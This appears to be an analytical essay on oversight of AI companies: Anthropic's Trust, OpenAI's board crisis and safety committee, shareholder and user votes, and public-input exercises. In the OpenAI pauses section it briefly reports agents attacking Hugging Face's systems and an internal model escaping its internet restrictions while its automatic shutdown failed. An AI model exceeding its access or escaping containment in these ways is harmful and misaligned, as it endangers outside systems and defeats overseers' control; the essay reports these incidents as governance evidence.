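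Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has avoided such a failure so far, perhaps because of its kill switch. But while such a switch makes trustees less likely to overreach, it also makes them more likely to do too little. Even if everyone acts in good faith, trustees who know they can lose their jobs for an unpopular decision will make fewer such decisions.

For about two decades, Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors settled their conflicts in private, so the lack of public clashes didn't mean that the directors did nothing. Anthropic's Trust may also have real influence in private. The published accounts of it are almost entirely about appointments, though, and none describes a case in which the trustees or their directors changed a management decision. After more than three years, it would be reasonable to expect Anthropic to give at least one example.

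### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had made the costly decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. It begins "We recently decided" and mentions neither the board nor the Trust. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also presents the news as coming from the chief executive.

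The "we" in the announcement leaves open how the decision was made. Amodei and his senior staff may have made it and told the board afterwards. The board may have voted on it, or the trustees may have pressed for it privately. Management may also have expected the Trust's directors to object to a November start and moved the date before anyone asked.

The timing offers a faint clue. Mowshowitz read the registration statement in late October and concluded that, apart from bringing in outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. About a month later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. The company may have changed its mind, and Stubbs had joined the Trust shortly before, but nothing connects that appointment to the delay. Registration statements are also cautious legal documents, so Anthropic may have been readier to act alone than it was willing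 to promise investors.

The delay would be weak evidence about the Trust's power even if the board had approved it, because Amodei, the chief executive, evidently wanted it. He had argued publicly since the autumn that AI companies should slow down. The Trust's power would matter most if Amodei wanted to start training and the Trust's directors thought it unsafe. Without a published rule that sends such decisions to the board, even the directors might not know beforehand whether they would get a vote.

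The delay is better evidence for the other half of the defence, insulation from investors. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Public shareholders could have done very little to stop it. But the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's four seats both protect management from those shareholders, and the founders could have delayed the training run just as easily without the Trust. Anthropic could clear up much of this by disclosing whether the board voted on the delay and who first proposed it.

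## OpenAI's foundation, safety committee and the 2023 dismissal of its chief executive

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had an open conflict between its overseers and its chief executive, which Anthropic has so far avoided. On 17 November 2023 the directors of its non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI has since reorganised under the supervision of two state attorneys general, who secured a written commitment that a safety committee can halt the release of a model.

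### November 2023

The non-profit's directors had full legal control of the commercial company. They chose their own successors and owed their duty to the charitable mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a full vote with Altman and Brockman opposed to Altman's removal, the other four would all have had to support it, because a 3–3 tie would have left him in place, and all four did. Three more directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, and on a board of nine the four would have needed a fifth vote.

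The board announced the dismissal on a Friday. The directors said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, according to a statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI after board finds he wasn’t ‘consistently candid’* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

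Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. Talks failed, and the directors appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

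Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. In return for the old directors' consent, Altman accepted an investigation, and neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat at once. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

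### Trust or safety

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal and found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted it, as Stokel-Walker notes. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the directors who dismissed Altman had acted within their discretion and had not expected this to destabilise the company, but his conduct had not required them to remove him. The directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a result that let him stay.

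More evidence emerged in October 2025, when Sutskever gave a deposition in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's departure from its non-profit origins. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the removal. The testimony supports the finding that mistrust was the cause. It also suggests that Sutskever correctly judged how the board would vote but badly misjudged how people outside it would react.

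However, trust and safety are hard to separate. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If directors can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, they can't judge whether a model is safe, even if no particular model worries them. The board's stated reason for dismissing him was in effect a complaint about the information that voters receive, which is one of the five checks.

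### Legal and actual power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish the political power that laws and institutions assign from the power that people actually have, which can come from money, weapons or the ability to act together. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), they model a group that loses the first kind of power and responds by investing more in the second, so policy may hardly change. One of their examples is the American South after the Civil War, where landowners kept control of politics even though former slaves had gained the vote.

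Altman lost his legal power over OpenAI that Friday but kept most of his actual power. The directors could appoint anyone they liked, but they could not make the staff work for that person. Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and was ready to hire its employees. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the employees had left, the directors would still have had legal control of OpenAI, but the company could not have done much.

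OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was running the company again at the end of the month, just as he would have been if they had kept him. The vote was genuine and legally binding, and the company initially obeyed it, but its steering effect on who ran OpenAI was close to zero. Poland's parliament had a similar experience in 1926, when it forced out ministers whom the president then reappointed. The president needed only his own signature to do this, whereas Altman needed the consent of the directors who had dismissed him.

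The episode is a poor example of guided democracy because Altman had not arranged to win the board's vote, and he lost it. The staff letter had no legal force, but it resembled a second vote, by a much larger electorate, that overruled the first. It fell well short of a model election because people signed under their own names while their colleagues and managers watched. But the near-unanimous result probably reflected real support for Altman, or at least real fear of what would happen to the company without him.

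The reversal may not have been inevitable. The directors gave the staff very little evidence for their decision, and Sutskever's memo stayed secret. If they had published their reasons on the first day and won the support of a few senior researchers, the staff might have split. The case shows that a board's legal power can fail against a popular chief executive, but not how much of the failure was due to poor preparation.

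### The restructuring of 2025

The dismissal also led to a change in the rules. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return. The first proposal would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This looks like the rule changes that followed bad election results in Russia and Poland, although OpenAI also had a financial motive, because investors wanted to put money into a more conventional company.

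The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could object to OpenAI's plan to end the non-profit's control of the business. Under their pressure, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. In October 2025 the attorneys general accepted a revised plan, under which the business became a public benefit corporation and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

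Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them for as long as it holds a special class of stock, which only the foundation's board can decide to give up. The memorandum calls the power to appoint "sole" but does not use that word for removal, which leaves open whether anyone else can remove directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. Altman would need the foundation's agreement to give himself a founders' share like Anthropic's.

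The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a weakening of its own rights. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation.

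The structure's weak point is the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. When the restructuring took effect, the two were identical except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that this greatly undermines the foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. To remove the company's directors, the foundation's directors would have to fire themselves. The overlap does little harm while the directors are independent of management, because they can dismiss the chief executive as company directors. But if management wins them over, no separate board can correct them. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors on both boards would find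 it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Delaware therefore required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors have no seat on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had evaluated advanced models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. California's version calls for one "current" director in addition to Kolter. It is unclear whether "current" means already on the board in October 2025, before Christiano joined.

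### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for capabilities that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests of each model the framework covers and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that he may renew. If the group takes too long, he can decide without it. By the first and last of the five checks, the group is about as weak as an overseer can be, though its advice may still be good.

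The Safety and Security Committee sits above this process, but the documents describe its role differently. Under the framework, the committee can see how decisions are made and review them, and the board can reverse them. Under the memorandum, the committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right keeps a model unreleased until the committee agrees, whereas a right of reversal lets the release go ahead unless the committee objects, which may be too late if people have already used the model to do harm. The memorandum also describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", so it may not have changed how releases work. The details are in a separate contract between the foundation and the company, and the memorandum requires OpenAI to give it to the attorney general but not to publish it.

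The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether it ever had, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The committee may therefore have vetoed some releases in private, and management may have changed other plans to avoid a veto.

The closest thing to a public test of the safety committee came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) presents the decision as the company's own and quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee might have insisted on the delay, management might have acted before the committee had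 to, or management might simply have agreed with its researchers.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI made two larger decisions that year about training models, and neither clearly required the committee's approval. The memorandum covers the company's safety practices in both developing and releasing models. But the strongest measure it names is halting a release, so the committee's right to stop a training run is less certain.

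The first pause followed two warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to slow development, as the framework required.

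Slowing is a weaker step than halting, but the difference may be justified, since failing to rule out a capability differs from finding it, and OpenAI may already have specified some of the safeguards. But the framework leaves that judgement to people the chief executive appoints, and he makes the final decision. Whoever classifies a model can largely determine whether the halting rule ever applies, which is a form of agenda control.

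On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July. OpenAI had restricted some research use of its models immediately after the Hugging Face attack, which may explain the earlier date.

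The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Condon places the decision on 25 September, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. If OpenAI's dates are right, the public learned of the pause five days after it began.

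OpenAI has not said who ordered either pause. Its August announcement uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the board nor the committee, and Condon attributes the September decision only to the company. Management most likely ordered both. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki, who had resigned over Altman's dismissal in 2023 and later became chief scientist, briefed reporters on the August pause. Altman discussed a voluntary pause, possibly together with rival companies, at a staff meeting shortly before the September pause, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI's new monitoring rules also leave urgent pauses to staff. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

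These pauses show that OpenAI can stop work even when stopping seriously harms its own interests. They are weak evidence of whether the committee could force it to stop, because management apparently wanted to. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner, the former director, welcomed the August pause as a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued there that more researchers would have left without it. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had already gone. If Freedman is right, the staff's actual power, which had restored the chief executive in 2023, now limited what he could do.

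On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If the safety committee had to approve that documentation, it would gain a clear vote on training. Without an approval requirement, management could write the documents and decide whether they were good enough.

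### Whether the new structure binds more than the old

The five checks give a mixed result when they compare the board that dismissed Altman with the committee that could now halt a release.

| Check | Non-profit board, November 2023 | Safety committee, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The board itself, including Altman | The foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's |
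| Agenda | Anything, including the chief executive's job | Safety and security; its right to stop training is unclear |
| Information | Depended heavily on Altman | The chair attends company board meetings, and the committee can demand reports |
| Binding force | Binding in law, but reversed within days | Binding in law, with a state able to enforce it; no publicly known test |
| Changing the rules or members | Most of the directors left under pressure | The foundation's board can do both, but must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority |

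The best argument for the new structure is that the safety committee can delay a model, a smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. The 2023 dismissal was the most drastic step the directors could take, and it threatened the jobs and savings of nearly everyone at OpenAI. Delaying one model for a few weeks threatens much less, so the staff have less reason to revolt and the chief executive less reason to fight. If he ignored the committee, California's attorney general could take the matter to court. Company directors who backed him for commercial reasons would break the rule that only the mission counts on safety questions. Kolter should also hear of problems sooner than the old directors, who by Toner's account learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

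Some of OpenAI's opponents accept part of this argument. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the plan, calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. But that proposal would have removed the non-profit's control altogether, so the new structure could improve on it without being stronger than the one that existed in 2023. The non-profit's board had also granted much of the committee's authority in September 2024, before the agreement, and the states mainly made that authority harder to take away.

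In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, but he returned so quickly that the episode supports Weissman's argument more than it weakens it. The safety committee's record is confidential, so it can't settle the question.

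The agreements with the states strengthen the foundation's legal power but don't change who holds power in practice, because OpenAI's staff can still resign and other companies would hire them. No attorney general could order them to stay. The staff may be less united behind Altman than they were in 2023, and researchers' objections seem to have been enough to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. If such researchers supported a halt, management would find it hard to override. But if most employees thought a halt would ruin the company, the committee would face the same pressure as the old board.

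## Votes by shareholders, users and the public at companies that keep control

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, put a long list of questions to their shareholders every year and publish the totals, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has a handful of members and keeps its votes secret. Meta and Alphabet both develop leading AI models, and their founders hold most of the votes. Their shareholder meetings are the closest thing in the industry to a managed election, because a very large electorate votes when the result is already certain.

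### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had 52.9% at Alphabet's, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The founders own less than 20% of each company's economic value. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public can buy carry one.

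Other shareholders regularly propose giving every share one vote. Neither company publishes results by share class, but outsiders can estimate how everyone else voted. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, records 1,313 million votes for equal voting and 3,648 million against. It also records 342.3 million Class B shares at the meeting, which carried 3,423 million votes. If all of those went against the proposal:

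outside votes against = 3,648 − 3,423 = 225 million

outside support = 1,313 ÷ (1,313 + 225) = 85%

In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter writer corpgov removed only Zuckerberg's own votes and got almost the same figure. The table applies the method to both companies and leaves out abstentions. Its data come from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) and the 2026 counts in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from such filings. The outside figures for Alphabet in 2025 use the 2026 number of Class B shares and are probably a little low.

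| Proposal | 2025 official | 2025 outside | 2026 official | 2026 outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: equal voting | 25.8% | 82% | 26.5% | 85% |
| Meta: report on AI data oversight | 9.9% | 32% | 10.2% | 33% |
| Alphabet: equal voting | 30.7% | 93% | 31.2% | 96% |
| Alphabet: report on AI data oversight | 12.4% | 38% | 12.3% | 38% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | no vote | no vote | 3.7% | 12% |

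Zuckerberg votes all his shares and some other shareholders don't vote, so he had about 69% of the votes cast on Meta's equal-voting proposal in 2026. Even if every other voter had supported it, the official result would have been only about 31% in favor. The official percentages therefore make equal voting look like a minority cause, whatever its support among other shareholders.

The method could overstate outside support at Alphabet, because people other than Page and Brin hold about a tenth of the Class B votes. Even if all those holders had voted for equal voting, about 74% of the Class A votes would have been in favor.

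The AI proposals would have failed even if every share had carried one vote. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, asked the companies for reports on AI data that would assess the risks of improperly using other people's data. About two-thirds of outside votes went against these proposals. Outside support for writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter was even lower. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Average official support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Ending founder control would therefore not by itself lead shareholders to demand much more oversight of AI, though it might change who sits on these companies' boards.

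Founder control did decide how often Meta's shareholders vote on executive pay. Meta held an advisory vote on the question in 2025. By the same arithmetic, about 93% of outside votes were for holding advisory pay votes every year, but Zuckerberg's votes produced a majority for every three years, as the board had recommended. The board adopted that schedule "based on these results", and Meta expects the next vote on frequency in 2031. A shareholder proposal for annual pay votes failed in 2026, although about 87% of outside votes supported it.

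A shareholder proposal on the audit committee's charter may have had some effect on Alphabet before anyone voted on it. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes this as the only proposal that influenced the company. If it did, this would be a case of anticipated reaction, but the only evidence is the order of events, and Alphabet had plenty of other reasons to want such a committee.

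Meta and Alphabet have made little effort to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. They have less need to, because their founders can outvote all other shareholders. In 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave out shareholder proposals. Alphabet sought to exclude one proposal and Meta none. Amazon, which has no majority holder, sought to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote.

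### When advisory votes work

Companies without a controlling shareholder sometimes follow advisory votes. Britain has required listed companies to hold advisory votes on executive pay since 2003. The accounting researchers Fabrizio Ferri and David Maber found that companies often responded to heavy opposition by removing the terms investors had criticised, such as generous payments to chief executives who had failed. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline narrowly lost the vote in 2003 and later shortened its chief executive's notice period.

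Close results allow a better test of whether such votes steer policy. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so if the companies fare differently afterwards, the result is the likely cause. The economists Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe used this comparison to study American governance proposals. On the day of the vote, share prices rose about 1.3% more after a narrow win than after a narrow defeat. Investors evidently expected boards to act on at least some of these results, though the law did not require it.

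Directors have a personal reason to listen to shareholders. Yonca Ertimur, Ferri and Stephen Stubben found that directors who carried out a proposal that had won a majority were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats. This pressure is much weaker where a founder elects the board. In 2026, Meta director John Elkann kept his seat despite winning only 44.6% of the votes that Zuckerberg did not hold, by corpgov's estimate. Outside shareholders at Meta can't produce a close result, so the findings on close votes are of little use for predicting what would follow from one there.

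Lawsuits have sometimes achieved more than shareholder votes. Google created a class of non-voting shares in 2012, mainly through its insiders' votes and against other shareholders' wishes, according to supporters of equal voting in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Zuckerberg's votes carried a similar plan at Facebook in 2016. Investors sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, a few days before the trial.

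### SpaceX, the owner of xAI

Elon Musk has more voting power at SpaceX than the founders of Meta or Alphabet have at their companies. SpaceX acquired xAI, his AI company, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the listing at about 82.4%. The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* reports that a filing in August confirmed he had held more than 82% since the listing. His Class B shares give him a separate right to elect a majority of the board. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), pension funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

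SpaceX also planned much tighter control of the agenda. Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from a group of large American investors, objected to bylaws that let shareholders submit a proposal only if they hold at least 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together have less than 18% of the votes, so no one could meet the second condition without asking Musk for his support. The bylaws also sent most shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or to compulsory arbitration and barred shareholders from suing as a group, which would make a case like the one against Facebook much harder to bring.

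Weak voting rights have not deterred investors. Lichtenberg reports, from data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed slightly. Founder control may not be the cause of the higher returns, since founders of the most promising companies can probably demand better terms. Anthropic's founders have a smaller majority than Musk or Zuckerberg, and less say over their board.

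### Facebook's user votes, 2009–2012

Facebook (now Meta) gave its users a vote in 2009 after many protested a change to its terms of service. Users could vote on a proposed change to the site's rules if it drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, as DW explains. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
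|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | Most for the existing policy | Adopted the new policy |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the existing policies | Adopted the new policies and ended voting |

Turnout in Facebook's 2009 governance vote was about a hundredth of what the rule required. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that Facebook said it would treat the result as valid anyway. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that the company would also consider lowering the threshold for future votes. The threshold was still 30% in 2012, when users voted against what Facebook wanted.

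In November 2012, Facebook proposed changes that included abolishing the votes themselves. AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that Facebook argued the system had encouraged quantity over quality in comments, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, urged users to vote no. According to the official result in Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), 589,141 of the 668,872 voters wanted to keep the existing documents. The Daily Dot estimated that a binding result needed about 300 million voters, roughly 450 times as many as took part.

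During the June vote, Manuel Schaeffer of the Oxford Internet Institute called the procedure a farce and argued that Facebook had designed the quorum so that users would not reach it. Facebook may have been naive when it first set the threshold at 30%, but after April 2009 it knew that about one user in 300 would vote. By keeping the threshold, it effectively decided that no vote would bind it. Poor publicity can't explain all of the low turnout, since Facebook promoted the December vote by email and in users' news feeds.

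One could reasonably object to letting 0.07% of users set the rules for a billion others, particularly when the voters were probably those who cared most about privacy. Facebook could have met that objection by putting the question to a random sample of its users, but it dropped the vote and kept the comment period.

### ICANN's elected directors

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, held an election in 2000 with no quorum of this kind. Anyone over 16 with an email and postal address could register. About 76,000 people completed registration and 34,000 voted. The voters elected five of the 19 directors, one for each region of the world. Two of the winners, Karl Auerbach in North America and Andy Müller-Maguhn in Europe, were prominent critics of ICANN.

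The elected directors had full votes on the board but were easily outnumbered. ICANN also set conditions on Auerbach's access to its corporate records, so he sued and won a court order in 2002. Later that year the board adopted new bylaws that abolished the public elections and let a nominating committee choose eight directors. The elected directors left in 2003. An advisory committee for individual users remained, and since 2010 user groups have been able to choose one voting director.

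ICANN's managers had practical objections to the elections. They couldn't easily check who was voting, and registration drives in Germany and Japan had given those countries great weight in their regions. Still, the voters' choice of directors took effect, unlike any choice made by Facebook's voters. A different result in North America would have put a different person on the board and probably spared ICANN a lawsuit. But the voters had no protection against the other directors, who could change the rules and did so within one term. ICANN's elected directors lost their seats without having won a major vote, whereas Sukarno replaced his parliament because it rejected a budget.

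### Facebookland

David Pozen, a Columbia law professor, compared Facebook with an authoritarian state in his Knight Institute essay *Authoritarian Constitutionalism in Facebookland* (2018). The legal scholar Kate Klonick had likened the company's rules on what users may post to common law, which courts develop case by case. Pozen objected that common law needs independent judges who publish written decisions and follow precedent, and Facebook had no such judges. In one of Klonick's examples, moderators removed a graphic photograph of the Boston Marathon bombing, as the rules required, and unnamed executives put it back because it was newsworthy. Pozen accepted that the executives may have been right, but he thought the case showed how easily they could set the rules aside.

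He thought two other comparisons might fit better. Authoritarian constitutionalism, as the legal theorist Alexander Somek describes it, keeps many features of a constitutional democracy but not democracy itself. In absolutist constitutionalism, a concept from the American legal scholar Mark Tushnet, a single ruler consults widely and generally protects civil liberties, but "decides on a course of action in the decisionmaker's sole discretion". Tushnet developed these ideas in an article centred on Singapore. He wanted to show that regimes between liberal democracy and outright dictatorship can have a real, if limited, commitment to constitutional rules.

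Unlike the ruler of a guided democracy, Tushnet's absolutist ruler doesn't need to hold elections or pretend that anyone else decides. The concept therefore describes a company's public consultation better than its annual meeting. It also allows for a ruler who acts in good faith. Pozen thought Facebook's concern for free speech seemed sincere, but he warned that under such a system civil liberties last only as long as they suit the ruler. He concluded that reformers should probably worry less about improving Facebook's content rules than about its power over digital media.

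### Meta's Oversight Board

About two weeks after Pozen's essay appeared, Zuckerberg announced plans for an independent body to hear appeals against Facebook's decisions on posts. The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, publish reasoned decisions meant to guide later cases. The board therefore supplies much of what Pozen had found missing. Meta funds the board through a trust. The company chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members.

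The Oversight Board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up bind Meta unless complying would break the law. Its policy recommendations are advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly. By 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. That figure counts small clarifications and major reforms equally.

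Some of the recommendations clearly mattered. In February 2024, in a case about an altered video of President Biden, the board criticised Meta's rules on manipulated media because they covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they had not said. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated images, video and audio, and credited the board's feedback. Meta had other reasons to act in an election year, but the new policy followed the board's argument closely.

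In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful conduct. This was the largest change to its content policy in years, and the Oversight Board had no vote on it. In April the board complained that Meta had acted hastily, departed from its usual procedure and published nothing to show that it had first examined the effects on human rights. The board could still order Meta to remove individual posts, and did so that month in three cases about riots in Britain. But Meta writes most of the rules the board applies, and can rewrite them without the board's consent.

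### Public input into AI models

AI developers have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process, defined as one in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. The placements in the right-hand column below are inferences from the paper's definitions.

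| Level | Who decides | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | Meta's rule changes of January 2025 |
| L1 | The company, after a public process that it starts and whose question it sets | The AI exercises described below |
| L2 | The process produces a usable rule, which applies unless the company vetoes or amends it by a set procedure | None of these cases |
| L3 | The process, whose result binds the company | None of the AI exercises |
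| L4 | As at L3, and the process starts automatically when a stated condition arises | Facebook's user votes, on paper |
| L5 | A system of checks and balances that also decides when and how to use such processes | None of these cases |

Facebook's 2009 rules rank surprisingly high on the scale of democracy because 7,000 comments triggered a vote that could bind the company, but the quorum reduced them to L1 in practice. The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts have the force of L3, but its members are appointed, so it does not really belong on the scale.

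In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, the best-documented of the AI exercises. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative, used an online tool to propose more than 1,100 principles for a chatbot and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's suggestions. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements that had support across different opinion groups and reworded them for training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own.

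The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories. The public's version was a research model, but Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. That principle, which appeared with Claude 3 in 2024, encouraged respect for the rights of disabled people.

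Claude 3 would probably have been trained without that principle if the participants hadn't proposed it, so the exercise did steer a detail of policy. But Anthropic chose which detail, and the participants had no way to insist on another. A company that can pick one suggestion from a long list will usually find one it already likes. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that its own staff wrote.

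In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it later formed a "collective alignment" team to build on their work. In 2025 the team asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed or clarified some passages of the Spec and left others alone. This exercise is also L1, although it affected the company's rules more directly than Anthropic's did.

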